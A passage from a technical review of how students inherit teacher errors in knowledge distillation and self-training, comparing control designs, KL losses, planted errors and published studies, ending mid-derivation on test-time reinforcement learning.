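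A one-sided sign test needs at least five pairs to reach the usual 5% level. If the labels have no effect, the chance that every difference is positive is 1 in 32 (about 3%) with five pairs, but 1 in 16 (about 6%) with four. Comparing controls with other controls shows how large an apparent effect the seeds can produce, because the true excess is zero by design.

### Inherited errors in jet tagging

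*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* combines several of these controls. The task is to distinguish top-quark jets from background jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. Six teachers each trained five small students, giving 30 pairs, and every student model also trained without a teacher. The distilled students learned from both the teacher's probabilities, weighted at 70%, and the true labels. Each model used a threshold that accepts half of the real top-quark jets, and any background jet it accepted counted as an error.

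The table shows the results for one student, a plain transformer, with three of the teachers. The numbers are averages over three training runs.

| Teacher | Teacher's errors repeated, without → with distillation | Other errors, without → with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ParT (the weakest) | 329 → 372 | 185 → 87 |
| L-GATr-slim | 261 → 283 | 253 → 88 |
| ParT, pretrained and fine-tuned (the strongest) | 211 → 235 | 303 → 100 |

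The strongest teacher accepts roughly 310 background jets. The student accepts about two thirds of these when trained without a teacher, and about three quarters after distillation. The difference is only about 8 points, so the 75% copy rate by itself would overstate how many errors the student inherits.

In each of the 30 pairs, distillation removed more repeated errors than it added. It added between 6 and 67 and removed between 74 and 203.

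With only two classes, a student that misclassifies a jet its teacher got wrong always makes the same error as the teacher, so the excess might come from students that had become worse at difficult jets in general. To test this, the researchers took background jets that one teacher wrongly accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if it had learned from the teacher that accepted it. The teachers were not equally accurate, but the researchers made the comparison in both directions, and a difference in overall quality between two students could not make each of them favour its own teacher's mistakes.

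Distillation also affected real top-quark jets. The researchers sorted the jets into ten groups by the probability the teacher gave the right class. In the least confident group, where the teacher rejected about half of the jets, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes. In the other groups where student and teacher differed, moving towards the teacher generally helped.

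For three of the teachers, the researchers trained the teacher three times and distilled each student run from the corresponding teacher run. For the other three, every student learned from the teacher's first run. This pairing is worth copying because an evaluator has to score a student against the run that taught it. Another run of the same teacher makes partly different errors.

### Planting an error in the teacher

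Control students only provide an estimate of how many natural errors a student would have made on its own. An evaluator can be more certain where an error came from by choosing a mistake in advance and training it into the teacher at a known rate. This is called a *planted error*. If students almost never make this mistake on their own, nearly every occurrence after training must have come from the teacher.

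Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted errors in language models. In their main task, a model receives eight items, such as products found in a search, and must return a list with an ID and a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned the teachers on lists, about 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. On new inputs, the teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their lists early. Before distillation, the students did so in at most 1 of 808 samples.

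The students learned by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, and at each point in it, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) with the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on situations its own answers lead to.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on the direction. If *t*(*v*) and *s*(*v*) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token *v*, then

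forward KL = Σ *t*(*v*) log[*t*(*v*)/*s*(*v*)],

reverse KL = Σ *s*(*v*) log[*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*)],

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. Both are zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so a student that minimised either one perfectly would end up with the teacher's error rate. The difference lies in the weights. Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would choose it, and reverse KL by how often the student would.

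Li and colleagues trained students with each loss for 42 steps. For comparison, they also fine-tuned students directly on lists that the teacher had written. The table shows the rise in the share of lists that end early, in percentage points:

| Student ← teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B ← 4B | 19.4% | < 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
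| Llama 3B ← 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B ← 9B | 22.0% | < 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B ← 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B ← 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B ← 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Students trained with forward KL inherited most or all of the error in every model family, while those trained with reverse KL inherited almost none. The same contrast appeared with a planted repeated ID in the middle of the list and with two kinds of error in database queries.

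### Why reverse KL passed on so little

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is that a student trained with reverse KL changes a choice in proportion to how often it already makes that choice. They call this the student-probability factor. Suppose the student has to choose between ending the list and continuing it, and let *s* and *t* now be the student's and teacher's probabilities of ending it early. If we treat this choice in isolation, one visit to it changes the student's log-odds, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)], in proportion to

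2(*t* − *s*) under forward KL, and

2*s*(1 − *s*) × (log[*t*/(1 − *t*)] − log[*s*/(1 − *s*)]) under reverse KL.

When *s* is tiny, the factor *s*(1 − *s*) makes the second expression tiny too, however large the gap to the teacher. For a teacher that ends 20% of lists early:

| Student's current probability of the error | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
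| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When a student makes the error in 0.07% of cases, reverse KL gives it a push about 50 times weaker than the other loss does. The two losses differ much less when the student already makes the error in 10% of cases.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the size of the training signal only where the student decides whether to end the list. They scaled the reverse-KL signal there up to the size of the forward-KL signal, without changing its direction or any other part of the answer. The Qwen3 students then ended about 20% of lists early and the Llama students about 24%. In the opposite experiment, they scaled the forward-KL signal at that decision down to the size of the reverse-KL signal. Qwen3's error rate then rose by 8.8 points, about half the rise with unscaled forward KL, and the Llama students never made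 the error.

These interventions are good evidence that the size of the signal matters. The formula is less reliable. It predicts the direction of the effect and where training should end up, but not the speed, because a language model's choices share parameters, so training on one affects the others.

### Transfer in longer runs

A student that hasn't acquired an error after 42 steps may still do so later. When the researchers continued reverse-KL training for 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students learned to end lists early, finishing at rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's. The other five stayed at or below 1 in 800 samples. Results like these need to be reported run by run, because the average over all eight would be about 7%, a rate that none of them had.

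With the same task and training recipe, 2 of 8 Olmo 3 students and 1 of 24 Llama students came to make the error persistently. So the delay depends on the model family, for unexplained reasons.

Students learned the error much sooner if they already made it occasionally. A Qwen3 student that initially ended 0.11% of its lists early saw that rate rise by 11.7 points within 42 steps of reverse KL training. From a starting rate of 0.05%, the rise was only 1 point. An error can also spread through a related habit. The researchers built a student that often continued past the end of the list and never stopped early. Reverse KL corrected the overrunning but led the student to end 9% of its lists early. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrunning just as well and caused almost no early endings. This clean teacher is the equivalent of a gold-trained control, since it differs from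 the other teacher only in the planted error.

Planted errors may not represent natural ones well. In a separate mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, students trained with reverse KL learned phrases typical of the teacher, however rare those phrases had been in the students' own answers. For phrases that never appeared in 1,024 of the student's initial answers, the typical student closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's frequency. Many of these phrases consist of words the student already used, and the longer training may also matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

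Abbasi planted a different kind of flaw, an artificial clue in the traffic data that gave away part of the right answer. Teachers that learned to rely on it became overconfident. Their students were also more overconfident than students of teachers trained without the clue, even though it could affect them only through their teachers' probabilities. The students' accuracy did not change, so a test that counted only wrong answers would have missed the inherited flaw.

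### Errors that greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the most probable next token. If a student has a 20% chance of ending the list early and an 80% chance of continuing, it will end early in about a fifth of its sampled answers but never under greedy decoding.

With Qwen3, students trained with forward KL made the planted error at about the teacher's rate when Li and colleagues sampled their answers, but their greedy answers were almost all valid. The teachers' greedy answers were also valid, so an evaluator who used greedy decoding to divide the test set would have found no planted errors among the teacher-wrong items and could not have calculated a copy rate for those errors. Greedy decoding did not always miss the problem, since forward KL made some of the greedy answers invalid with Llama and Olmo 3.

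The majority-label condition predicts the same pattern, because the right answer has an 80% share and the wrong one has only 20%. The error disappears in a classifier that always outputs its top choice, but remains in a language model whose users receive sampled answers. Evaluators should therefore test students with the settings they will have in use. Li and colleagues drew four samples for each test input.

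The measured copy rate also depends on what counts as a copy. In one experiment, the planted error was a ten-token ID that did not belong to any item. Students trained with forward KL never wrote this ID, but 12.3% of their answers contained some other nonexistent ID in the same place. They had learned to depart from the real IDs without learning what the teacher wrote instead. An exact-match copy rate would be zero here, even though the teacher had caused the errors.

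### A second training arm as a positive control

A student may show no sign of an error because training doesn't pass the error on, because the student can't learn it, because the training data rarely includes the relevant situation, or because the test fails to detect it. A *positive control* is a comparison in which the effect should appear if the experiment is working.

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the forward-KL students are the controls. They had the same starting model, teacher, prompts, number of training steps and testing procedure as the reverse-KL students. They acquired the planted error, which shows that students could learn it within 42 steps and that the test could detect it. The near-zero results for reverse KL can therefore be attributed to the loss. The students fine-tuned on the teacher's lists support the same conclusion.

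The positive control did not always succeed. In another task, the model had to list the names in a text, and the planted error replaced the first name with the word after it. The teacher made this error in 14.5% of eligible samples. Students trained with forward KL made it in only 0.6% of samples, and students trained with reverse KL never did. Because the forward KL rate was so low, the experiment could hardly have detected transfer under either loss. Li and colleagues call this test uninformative and attribute the result to how rarely training reached the relevant decision.

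The researchers handled a similar problem in database queries more successfully. The planted error changed a limit of one result to two, and only about one in eight training prompts involved such a limit. They trained both groups of students for 210 steps and compared them at the first checkpoint where the forward-KL students, the positive control, made the error at least half as often as the teacher. At that checkpoint, step 84, the forward-KL students made the error in 12.8% of eligible samples, the teacher in 12.9%, and the reverse-KL students in none. This rule ensured that the comparison came after enough training for students to learn the error.

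A positive control can also show that a student is too small. In the jet-tagging experiments, a transformer with about 1,200 parameters ended up no closer to its teacher with distillation than without it. Such a student would inherit few of its teacher's errors, whatever they were.

The company with the support messages could build a positive control by planting an error in the training labels. It might relabel all messages about forgotten passwords as "billing", a mistake its classifier would rarely make otherwise, and train a second classifier on the altered set. If that classifier sends new password messages to billing, then a classifier trained this way can learn a systematic error of this size, and the test can detect it. The planted error should be about as common, and about as hard to recognise, as the natural errors the company is worried about, because a classifier can learn a rule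 about the word "password" and still miss a subtler pattern in the teacher's labels.

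## What studies that split by teacher correctness have found

Several studies have compared students with their teachers separately on items the teacher got right and items it got wrong, but few scored a control student on the same items. The results seem to conflict, since students corrected many of their teachers' errors in some studies, while in others most of the students' errors were on items the teacher also got wrong. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

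### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues published an early version of the split. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model on those labels.
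3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it can do.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The main measure was the share of the score gap between the teacher and the gold-trained model that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the gold-trained model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

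The researchers then measured how often student and teacher agreed on all items, and separately on those the teacher got right and those it got wrong. Larger students agreed less with the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because the training rewarded imitation and the larger students had more capacity for it. They suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

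There is a simpler explanation. The language tasks had two classes, so a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher is always right. The finding therefore means that larger students got more of the teacher-wrong items right, as larger models would probably do whatever labels they trained on. The amount of inheritance could even rise with size, as in this invented example:

| | Small student | Large student |
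|---|---|---|
| Teacher's errors copied after training on the teacher's labels | 60% | 45% |
| Teacher's errors copied after training on gold labels | 50% | 20% |
| Excess copy rate | 10 points | 25 points |

Burns and colleagues used models of each size trained on gold labels to calculate how much of the performance gap the students recovered, but they published agreement split by teacher correctness only for students of the weak teacher.

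How accuracy changed during training is better evidence that students learned errors from the labels. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. Since no example had been repeated, the student couldn't have been memorising individual labels through repetition, so it was probably learning some of the teacher's errors as patterns. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap, but this isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires gold labels.

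Burns and colleagues also tried a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the teacher fell mainly on items the teacher had labeled wrong. In a handful of settings, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the teacher's. The confidence loss also reduced the benefit of stopping training at the best moment from 15 points to about 5. Only the loss changed in this comparison, so the student's size can't explain why it made fewer of the teacher's errors. But the confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students, and it helped little where teacher and student were close in ability.

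### Errors that are easy to imitate

In further experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's accuracy fixed and changed the kind of error it made. They took the internal representation that a language model computes for science questions, a long list of numbers called features, and trained simple linear classifiers on it. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three sets of labels:

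- **The teacher's own labels.** The student was hardly more accurate than the teacher, and agreed with it much more often than the teacher was right.
- **Gold labels with random errors**, at the same error rate. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **The teacher's labels with random errors added.** The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the researchers added the noise.

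In the last case, a real student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, after learning from a training set that contained both. The majority-label condition predicts the same result for an ideal student.

The researchers also altered gold labels on the full language tasks. They put the errors on the longest texts in one set and on the shortest in another. In other sets, the errors were on the items where a model trained on gold labels was least confident, or where it was correct and most confident. All the sets had the same error rate as the weak teacher's labels, but the share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. Students learned the errors on the longest texts much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

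In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the weak teacher's answer to every text and asking the student for its own. Students then recovered on average 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6%, compared with around 80%. Burns and colleagues warn that the students in their main results may have avoided many errors because they could not easily predict what a weaker model would say. A future model that has learned a great deal about people might easily predict a human supervisor's mistakes.

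Ease of imitation may also help explain why students in the experiments of Goel and colleagues gained less from teachers they already resembled.

### A gain on the teacher's worst half

A student that is generally weaker than its teacher can also outperform it on a particular task. In *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 30 human-labelled examples in its prompt and had it mark the grammatical structure of sentences from news articles. They trained T5-Base, a much smaller model, on the teacher's labels for 4,000 sentences. On another 4,000 sentences, the student's F1 score was about 13 points higher than the teacher's.

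To find out where the student did better, they sorted these new sentences by the teacher's score and split them into a better and a worse half. With enough training data, the student almost matched the teacher on the better half and outscored it on the worse half. They concluded that the student corrects the teacher's mistakes and keeps almost all of what the teacher gets right.

But sorting by the teacher's score produces some of this pattern by itself, because the worse half contains sentences on which the teacher was unlucky as well as sentences that are hard. A rough calculation shows how much. Assume that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, and that the correlation between the two models' scores on the same sentence is ρ. If both models are equally good overall, the student will appear better on the worse half, and worse on the better half, by about

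0.8 × σ × (1 − ρ).

With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.6, that is 6.4 points. If the teacher averages 70 overall, the result is:

| | Teacher's worse half | Teacher's better half |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.0 | 86.0 |
| Student that is no better overall | 60.4 | 79.6 |
| Student that is 6.4 points better on easy and hard sentences alike | 66.8 | 86.0 |

The student in the last row is a better parser overall, and its advantage is unrelated to where the teacher fails. It only seems to correct the teacher's mistakes while retaining everything the teacher got right.

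Selection cannot produce an overall gain, however, because its effects on the two halves cancel. The student's 13-point advantage across all the sentences is therefore sound evidence that it improved on its teacher. If it only matched the teacher on the better half, it must have gained about 26 points on the worse half. Selection alone could explain this imbalance only if the correlation between the two parsers' scores were as low as 0.2 (with σ = 20). The correlation is probably higher, since long sentences are hard for both parsers. If it were 0.6, selection would account for about half of the imbalance.

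The size of the true gain is less certain. On the standard test set for these news sentences, students trained on 20,000 of the teacher's labels beat the teacher by only 2.5 to 4 points. With a gain that small, selection could explain the whole imbalance. Sorting the sentences by whether one run of GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled them correctly, then comparing the student with a second run, would have removed the part due to chance in the teacher's answers.

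Zhao and colleagues also ran a more direct test of copying. From the training sentences on which the student had matched the teacher perfectly, they chose 100 that the teacher had labelled well (average F1 of 96.3 against the gold labels) and 100 that it had labelled badly (average F1 of 31.8). They then trained a new student without these 200 sentences and tested it on them. The new student closely matched the teacher's good labels but not the bad ones. The first student had therefore memorised the bad labels one by one rather than learning a rule that would reproduce them on new sentences.

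The result has limited reach because the two groups were extreme. A label with an F1 of 31.8 is probably wrong in ways that follow no pattern. If the teacher consistently attaches a certain kind of phrase to the wrong word, a student could easily learn that error, but a sentence containing it might still score 85 and fall into neither group.

### Overlapping errors in named-entity recognition

The evidence for copying is stronger in a study of named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying them as people, places and so on. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had large language models label four datasets of news, Wikipedia and biomedical text. They trained small models on these labels, had the language models label the test texts too, and checked whether each of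 a student's errors fell at a place where its teacher had also erred. The results for XLM-RoBERTa, the larger of their two student models, were:

| Student's error | Share that fell where the teacher also erred |
|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 81.1% |
| Missed name | 78.9% |
| Invented name | 63.4% |
| Right boundary, wrong type | 55.1% |

They conclude that students largely inherit missed names and wrong boundaries, while errors in entity type depend less on the teacher. A plausible reason is that the first two often follow from a consistent reading of the task. If a language model never counts nationalities as names, or always leaves the title out of "President Lincoln", a student can learn that as a rule.

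Like "backward error compatibility", these percentages are shares of the student's errors, and they include places where the two models made different mistakes, so they are not copy rates. Suppose a student misses 200 names, and the teacher also missed 158 of them (79%). If the teacher missed 200 names in total, the student missed 79% of those too, but if the teacher missed 800, the student missed only about 20% of them.

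Merdjanovska and colleagues trained the same models on gold labels but published only their overall F1 scores, not where their errors fell. Those scores still give a rough idea of what a control would show:

| Dataset | Student trained on the language model's labels | Same model trained on gold labels | Language model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 84.4 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 71.2 | 85.4 | 74.2 |
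| OntoNotes | 65.5 | 82.0 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 70.3 | 79.7 | 73.4 |

If we treat 100 minus the F1 score as an error rate, the student's rate on NoiseBench is about 15.6 and the gold-trained model's is about 5.2. The lowest overlap between the student's errors and the teacher's, for any type of error, was 55%. Even if only that share of the student's errors overlapped, they would come to 8.6, which is more than the gold-trained model's total. The same holds on OntoNotes and BC5CDR but not on Wikigold. An F1 score is only a rough guide to the number of errors, and the shares may differ between datasets. Still, the names the teacher got wrong are unlikely to be simply hard for the student model, since it got many more of them right after training on gold labels.

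Another comparison confirms that the wrong labels lowered the student's score. On NoiseBench, the researchers trained a smaller student, DistilBERT, on noisy labels but left every wrongly labelled word out of the loss. It scored almost as well as when it trained on gold labels. The student improved less when they left out a wrong label only while the student's prediction differed from it, because a wrong label that the student already predicts then stays in training and reinforces the error.

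These comparisons can't separate the effect of the teacher's particular errors from the general effect of noisy labels. That would require training another student on equally noisy labels from a different source and scoring it at the same places in the text.

### Comparisons with a control student

*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes students that can serve as controls. Its models were trained to answer questions about music, speech and other sounds through heavy background noise. The teacher and student started as copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The teacher heard a clean recording, while the student heard the same recording with noise and learned to bring its word probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student also received rewards for correct answers, plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher, but only when its own answer was right.

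The researchers divided 3,596 test questions by whether the teacher was right. In this table, the figures for teacher-right questions are calculated from their other percentages:

| Model, tested on noisy audio | Right, on teacher-right questions | Right, on teacher-wrong questions | Gave the teacher's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 39.80% | 33.87% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 71.6% | 43.44% | 31.08% |
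| Comparison method | 73.6% | 43.30% | 32.68% |
| EchoDistill | 76.8% | 42.11% | 34.15% |

EchoDistill had the highest overall accuracy, at 62.99%. The comparison method, ordinary reinforcement learning with an added term that pulls the student towards the teacher, reached 61.54% but corrected slightly more of the teacher's errors. Luo and colleagues write that their results "do not justify a claim that EchoDistill reliably corrects teacher errors".

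The student fine-tuned on correct answers is the nearest to a gold-trained control. It also received noisy audio but had no teacher. EchoDistill gave the teacher's wrong answer 3.1 percentage points more often than this student did. The percentages imply 1,432 teacher-wrong questions, so the difference is 44 questions. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.4 points either way. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires answers to individual questions. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because each method had only one trained model.

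Learning from the teacher helped overall. Compared with the fine-tuned student, EchoDistill correctly answered about 113 more of the questions the teacher got right and only 19 fewer of those the teacher got wrong. Distilled students in the jet-tagging study showed the same pattern, with a large gain where the teacher was right and a smaller loss where it was wrong.

EchoDistill gave the teacher's wrong answer only 0.3 points more often than the untrained student did, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers reduced that rate by 2.8 points. Learning from the teacher therefore seems to have prevented an improvement that training would otherwise have brought. An evaluator who compared EchoDistill only with the untrained student would miss this and conclude that it had inherited almost none of the teacher's errors.

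By this count, the teacher was wrong on 40% of the questions, but in the main evaluation the same model answered 76.56% of clean recordings correctly. The two evaluations evidently used different scoring, so some of the 1,432 questions may not be real teacher errors.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, created images that the teacher, an image classifier, got wrong. They slightly altered each of 5,000 photographs to make the teacher change its answer, which worked for about 85% of them. They showed only those images to the students, which were smaller classifiers. Some students had learned from both true labels and the teacher, while the controls had learned from true labels alone.

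Images designed to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled a ResNet-18 student 44.2% of the time when the student had trained independently and 48% to 52% of the time when it had learned from the teacher, an increase of about 4 to 8 points. A second test, with a different teacher and student, checked whether distillation makes students easier to fool in general. It used images designed to fool an unrelated network, and these fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The extra vulnerability was therefore specific to images designed to fool the teacher.

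The effect also depended on the type of network. When the teacher was a vision transformer, which processes images very differently from the student, the images that fooled it did not fool its students more often than they fooled independent students. These images are artificial and test weaknesses that someone has to search for. A student that changes its answer also may not choose the same wrong class as the teacher.

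### Rare and difficult classes

Other studies group items by class or by type of person instead of by the teacher's answer. This split is coarser, but it can show systematic errors, because a teacher that does badly on a whole class probably makes errors a student can learn.

In *Teacher's pet* (2021), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers on a mixture of true labels and a teacher's probabilities, and compared them with the same models trained on true labels alone. On ImageNet, with teacher and student of the same size, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Worst-class accuracy fell in all six combinations of teacher and student, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 2.6 points across ten classes is only 13 images, but the consistent direction makes chance a less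 likely explanation. The ten worst classes were identified separately for each model, so the result doesn't show that any particular class got worse.

Distillation sometimes helped the worst class, as it did on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. After the researchers removed many images to make some classes rare, distillation raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5. On a similarly unbalanced collection with only ten classes, accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.4 points, so rarity alone doesn't determine whether distillation hurts it.

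Lukasik and colleagues divided the unbalanced 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups the teacher, on average, gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The students were generally even less accurate than the teacher on these groups. Selecting groups where the teacher did poorly would have made the students look better by comparison, so this is fairly strong evidence that students can amplify a teacher's weaknesses.

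Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people while raising it on average. In an experiment on census data with random forests, which average many decision trees, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found a similar weakness in students that had no true labels at all. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, labelled texts for RoBERTa, a small text classifier. For each dataset, the researchers trained five students per set of labels and five on gold labels. On film reviews, which have two equally common classes, the students were within a point of the gold-trained ones. On political manifestos, where the classes are unbalanced, the gap was much larger:

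| Labels for the manifestos | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same prediction in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 83.6% | 79.4 | 82% |
| From the 3-billion-parameter model | 66.0% | 41.9 | 50% |
| From the 7-billion-parameter model | 71.5% | 60.6 | 30% |

Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, so a larger drop in macro-F1 than in accuracy suggests trouble with rare classes. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the language model and its students did badly on those classes. They didn't count how many individual errors the students shared with the language model. A student that sees few examples of a rare class may fail on it without learning a particular mistake from the teacher.

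The last column shows that a single training run can be misleading. When trained on labels from the larger model, the five students did not all give the same answer on 70% of the test texts.

Lu and Smith also tried replacing some of the larger model's labels with gold ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about didn't help, and accuracy on the manifestos stayed at about 71%. Replacing the labels that changed when they put different examples in the prompt raised it to 81.6%. But they probably replaced a different number of labels in each case, so it isn't clear that the unstable labels were the most harmful.

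### Why the results differ

| Study | Teacher → student | Items or errors compared | Result | Control on the same comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Small → large language models | Teacher-right and teacher-wrong items | Larger students agree less with errors | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo → T5-Base | Teacher's better and worse halves | Student ahead on the worse half | No |
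| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Large language models → XLM-RoBERTa | Student's errors, by whether the teacher also erred | 55% to 81% overlap | Overall F1 only |
| Luo and colleagues | Model with clean audio → its copy with noisy audio | Teacher-right and teacher-wrong questions | 34.15% of errors copied, 31.08% without a teacher | Yes |
| Ojha and colleagues | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | Images that fool the teacher | 48–52% fool the student, 44.2% without a teacher | Yes |
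| Lukasik and colleagues | ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | Ten worst classes | 2.6 points lower with distillation | Yes, by class |
| Lu and Smith | Qwen2.5 → RoBERTa | Whole test set and rare classes | Lower scores, especially on rare classes | Yes, but no split by teacher correctness |

The overlap of about 80% in the named-entity study and the copy rate of about 34% for EchoDistill measure different things. Of EchoDistill's 1,331 errors, 829 (62%) fell on questions its teacher also got wrong, an overlap in the same range as that of the named-entity students. The student fine-tuned without a teacher had an overlap of 57%, so a high overlap of this kind can occur with almost no inheritance.

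The studies also differed in whether students trained on correct answers. In the experiments with EchoDistill, altered photographs and jets, students learned from correct answers as well as from a teacher, and their excess copy rates were modest, at roughly 3 to 8 points. The named-entity students had only the teacher's labels, so nothing in their training contradicted the teacher's systematic errors, and they may well have inherited more of them.

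A student's prior knowledge matters for the same reason. The large models in the weak-to-strong experiments had probably learned much of what they needed in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly specified the task. XLM-RoBERTa, by contrast, had to learn each dataset's rules for where a name begins and ends from the labels, and pretraining gives little help with such conventions.

The kind of error can matter more than all of this. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models ignored random errors but quickly learned errors on long texts, and they recovered almost none of the performance gap when the text included the teacher's answer. The form of training matters too. In the planted-error experiments with language models, changing only the loss determined whether students acquired the error within 42 steps. A copy rate from one study therefore poorly predicts the rate on another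 task. The company with the support messages would learn more from a few hundred gold labels for its own messages than from any of these percentages.

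## Testing when the student becomes the next teacher

In self-training over several rounds, each student labels the data for the next one. If the first student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, it already has all of the teacher's errors, so a copy rate of 90% after the first round means that training removed a tenth of them. The evaluator needs to know whether the original errors persist, whether they spread to items the model used to get right, and whether the model becomes more confident in them.

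### Following the same errors through every round

The test extends the one-round design:

1. Run the starting model on the test items and divide them by whether it is right. Keep this split for every round.
2. After each round, count the items that went from wrong to right, those that went from right to wrong, and those that still have the same wrong answer.
3. Record the probability the model gives to the original wrong answer on every item it first got wrong.
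4. Train a second model from the same starting point for the same number of rounds, but correct or remove its wrong pseudo-labels.

Suppose the company's classifier labels new support messages and trains on its own labels for three rounds. In this invented example, all the changes are relative to the starting model:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 test messages | 92.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
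| Wrong to right, of 80 | – | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Right to wrong, of 920 | – | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Same wrong answer, of 80 | 80 | 66 | 64 | 63 |
| Average probability of the original wrong answer, over all 80 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| Original errors made with at least 90% confidence | 8 | 19 | 38 | 57 |

Accuracy barely changes, but the errors become much harder to catch. A person who checks every message on which the classifier is less than 90% confident would see 72 of the 80 errors at the start. After three rounds, that person would miss 57 of the same errors. The 15 messages that went from right to wrong are also worth reading, because if most of them are cancellation messages that the classifier now labels "billing", the original error is spreading.

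Redrawing the split each round, so that every student is tested on the errors of its immediate teacher, conceals persistent errors. In the earlier example of repeated runs, the teacher always mislabels 50 messages and has a 10% chance of mislabelling each of 300 others, which gives about 80 errors per run. Suppose the student in every round behaves in the same way. With a new split every time, each student seems to correct about 27 of its teacher's 80 errors, or 34%. At that rate, only about 23 of the original errors should remain after three rounds, but all 50 persistent errors are still there and accuracy has not changed. With the first-round split, the recovery rate is 34% after the first round and still 34% after the third.

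The second model in step 4 is the control student. Correcting its wrong labels gives it information the first model never had, so removing the mislabeled items is a closer test of the harm wrong labels do. But mislabeled items tend to be hard, so removing them leaves a smaller and easier training set. Training another model with the same number of items removed at random can show how much the smaller size matters.

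### When the majority answer becomes the target

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, is self-training with very short rounds. A language model answers each unlabelled question many times, often 64, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training rewards the samples that match the pseudo-label, and the updated model then answers again. If the most frequent answer is wrong, training makes it even more frequent.

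He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed this loop mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to the reward is then

*p*_new = *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*), with *m* = e^(1/β).

With *m* = 1.5, a question on which a wrong answer narrowly leads would develop as follows:

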